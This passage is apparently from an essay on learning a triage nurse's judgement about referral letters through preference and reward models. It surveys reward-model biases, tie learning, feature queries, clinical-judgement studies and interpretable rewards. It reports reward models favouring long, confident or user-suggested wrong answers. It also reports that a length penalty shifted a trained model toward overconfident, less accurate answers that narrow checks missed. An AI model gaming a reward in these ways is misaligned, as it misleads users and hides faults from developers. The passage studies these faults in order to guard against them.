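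None of the five did. An older model usually chose the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short, so it was responding to length more than to mathematics. The developers of several newer models had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues also found that the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. On questions the models could otherwise answer, they preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time if the user had suggested it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text to the features that may mislead a reward model.

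Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. A model learns to rely on an irrelevant feature if the preferred answers have more of it, or if it is correlated with a feature that matters. Both conditions depend on where the comparisons come from, so more comparisons from the same source will have the same pattern.

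Moya and colleagues address this by adding ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, which pushes the model towards giving the feature no weight. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers the same, so they look for the ties where the scores differ most. Choosing ties this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as choosing them at random, but with fewer ties.

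Using two versions of a letter as a tie generalizes the constructed letter about the hernia. Whoever writes the two versions has to know which feature is irrelevant and change it without changing anything that matters. This is fairly easy when the feature is the length of a note to the clerk, but much harder when it is a doctor's tone, because the nurse may be responding partly to that tone.

### Asking which features matter

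An analyst can also ask the nurse why she preferred one letter to the other. Basu and colleagues tested such feature queries on driving. After choosing between two short simulated drives, people said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their choice. The program assumed that they would tend to name the feature *f* with the largest value of

θ_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|

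where θ_f is the feature's weight in the person's reward function and the second part is how much the two drives differ in that feature. If somebody names distance from other cars although the drives hardly differ in it, the program infers that distance matters to them a great deal.

Ten students answered 20 questions with the feature query and 20 without it. The program learned a reward function from each set and used each function to drive in ten new situations. Participants chose the drive based on feature queries 74% of the time. Each question with a feature query supplied two answers instead of one, so some of the gain probably came from the extra information, but most participants found the extra question useful.

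In a pilot study, feature queries also seemed to make the comparisons more reliable. Basu and colleagues estimated that people choosing between two drives whose rewards differed by one point would pick the better one 83% of the time without feature queries and over 99% with them. For the questions with feature queries, the program had chosen drives that differed in few features, which may have made the choice easier. Either way, an analyst would do well to give the nurse pairs of letters that differ in only one or two respects.

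Peng and colleagues went further and drew conclusions from what people left out. In their main task, people chose between mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. If somebody said only colour mattered, the program swapped the other features between the two mushrooms and assumed the preference would stay the same. One answer could produce several training examples. The method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to learn accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the full method did not take significantly longer than plain comparisons.

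However, the researchers had given participants the reward function and taught them to calculate with it. The study therefore shows that people can report a rule they have just read, but it doesn't show that they can report one they follow without knowing it. It is also risky to assume that whatever a real expert leaves out is irrelevant. The nurse never mentioned duplicates because they were too obvious to her, and a program that made this assumption would turn such omissions into false training examples.

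The reasons she does give may also be wrong, since people can confidently give reasons that played no part in their choice. The analyst can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it with a constructed letter. If the nurse says that weight loss decided her choice, she should choose differently when shown the same letter with the weight loss removed.

### Whether the judgement is worth copying

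A model that perfectly reproduced the nurse's choices would also reproduce her mistakes. An imperfect copy can do slightly better than the original, as Goldberg (1970) found with clinical psychologists in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He reanalysed the judgements of 29 psychologists who had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that person's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the weighted sum with the actual diagnoses.

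In 25 of the 29 cases (86%), the model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. The margin was small. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, 79% of the models were still more accurate than the psychologists they copied.

The likely reason is consistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same result. Goldberg's equation for the model's advantage shows both what the copy gains and what it loses:

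advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (0.46).
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77 on average).
- G is how closely those two weighted sums agree (0.68).
- C is how closely the psychologist's departures from the weighted sum follow real patterns that the best sum misses (0.08).

With these averages, the model gains 0.072 by being consistent and loses 0.046 because a weighted sum can't reproduce the useful part of the psychologist's departures, for a net gain of about 0.03. The loss is small here, but it comes from leaving out the kind of judgement that the nurse might be unable to state. A more complex model could preserve more of that judgement, though it might also learn some of the inconsistency.

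Two of Goldberg's other comparisons suggest better options when a clinic can use them. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, which beat the typical model, and a model of that average did no better. A simple formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44. Goldberg proposed copying experts only where nobody has enough information about outcomes to derive such a formula. He also quotes a warning that if judges share a misconception, the model will reproduce it.

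It isn't clear how much of the models' success came from the psychologists' particular weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights outperformed real judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. If this holds at the clinic, the nurse's most valuable contribution may be to say which features matter and whether each makes a letter more or less urgent. Interviews are good at getting this information. The exact weights, which she would struggle to state, may matter less.

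Learning from an expert's choices is not much use if the expert's intuition is unsound. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain valid cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a good sign that either condition holds.

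One of their examples is close to the clinic's problem. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't say how. Asking them about specific incidents revealed the cues they used, some of which were new to the medical literature. Another example shows how experience can mislead. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

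Kahneman and Klein also stress that professionals usually have real expertise in some of their tasks but not others. The same might be true of the nurse's decisions.

| What she judges | Does the letter contain valid cues? | Does she learn when she was wrong? | Should the system copy her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a letter is a duplicate | Yes | Usually within days | Yes |
| Whether a letter lacks something important | Yes | Yes, when she rings the doctor | Yes |
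| Whether a routine letter conceals a serious illness | Probably | Seldom | Only after checking hospital admissions |
| Whether a patient will miss the appointment | Few | Yes, from the clerk | Probably not |

The third row is the most worrying because it covers the unusual letters for which the clinic most wants her intuition. If nobody tells her about the emergencies among patients she ranked low, she has had little chance to correct a bad habit, despite her years of experience.

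### What the clinic can no longer read

Even if the judgement is sound, a learned specification is harder to inspect and change than a schema. In a database, the hospital's target for urgent letters is a single value in a table, which anybody with access can read and change. A reward model may have learned the same target from thousands of examples without storing it in any particular place. If the hospital shortens the target, the developers have to collect new judgements, retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed. If a patient asks why she waited twelve weeks, the clinic can show her the model's score but can't tell her which rule produced it.

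Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried to make part of such a model readable. They used a language model to turn each film or moral dilemma into a list of 4,096 numbers, none with an obvious meaning. Another model generated reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The researchers then located each dimension among the numbers and used 20 of a person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave it. The named dimensions predicted people's other choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

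Some of the 899 participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw written statements of what it had inferred about them. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change its strength, for example from "like" to "love".

| Type of correction | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
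| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The small fall for films could easily be due to chance, but those participants clearly preferred the profile that included their corrections. People can therefore be more satisfied with a description of their preferences even when it predicts their choices no better. Even if the nurse approves a readable summary of the ranking model, the clinic should test the model on letters she has not yet sorted.

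The ten dimensions also captured only about 15% of the variation among the options. A readable model has to leave things out, and if nobody names a dimension for withdrawn letters, the nurse will have no statement about them to correct. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a related design in which a reward model bases its score on named concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every concept in every pair would cost too much, so the program uses expected information gain to choose which labels to request. Like the database method, both designs require elements that somebody can name.

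### Checking learned judgements against stated rules

Another possibility is to combine a learned score with rules the nurse can state. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the obvious way to do this, adding the rules to the training reward, can replace one fault with another. They trained a small language model with one of the reward models that had shown a length bias, and subtracted points for every word or part of a word in an answer.

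With the heaviest penalty, the average length fell from 204 to 170 of these units, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those and the length would have thought the penalty worked. Training without the penalty didn't cause this decline. This may be because hedging takes up words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway.

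Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can't use scores on a fixed set of answers to tell a successful correction from one that moves the fault elsewhere. Developers have to examine what the system produces after training, and measure features they were not trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

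A safer arrangement for the clinic is to keep the stated rules out of training and apply them to the finished ranking. For example, the nurse may have said that a letter mentioning coughed-up blood always belongs in the top group. If the learned model ranks such a letter lower, the clinic moves it to the top group and the nurse reads it. The rules also give the clinic a part of the system it can read and correct, but developers who repeatedly retrained the model to satisfy them could recreate the problem that Lamparth and colleagues found.

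The nurse should also read letters that the model ranks highly when no stated rule explains why. If she recognises a reason she had never mentioned, the analyst can test it with a constructed letter and then add it to the rules. If the letters have only their length in common, the analyst can write a shorter version of each with the same content and add the two versions to the next round of training as a tie. Neither check will catch a serious case that both the rules and the model rank too low.
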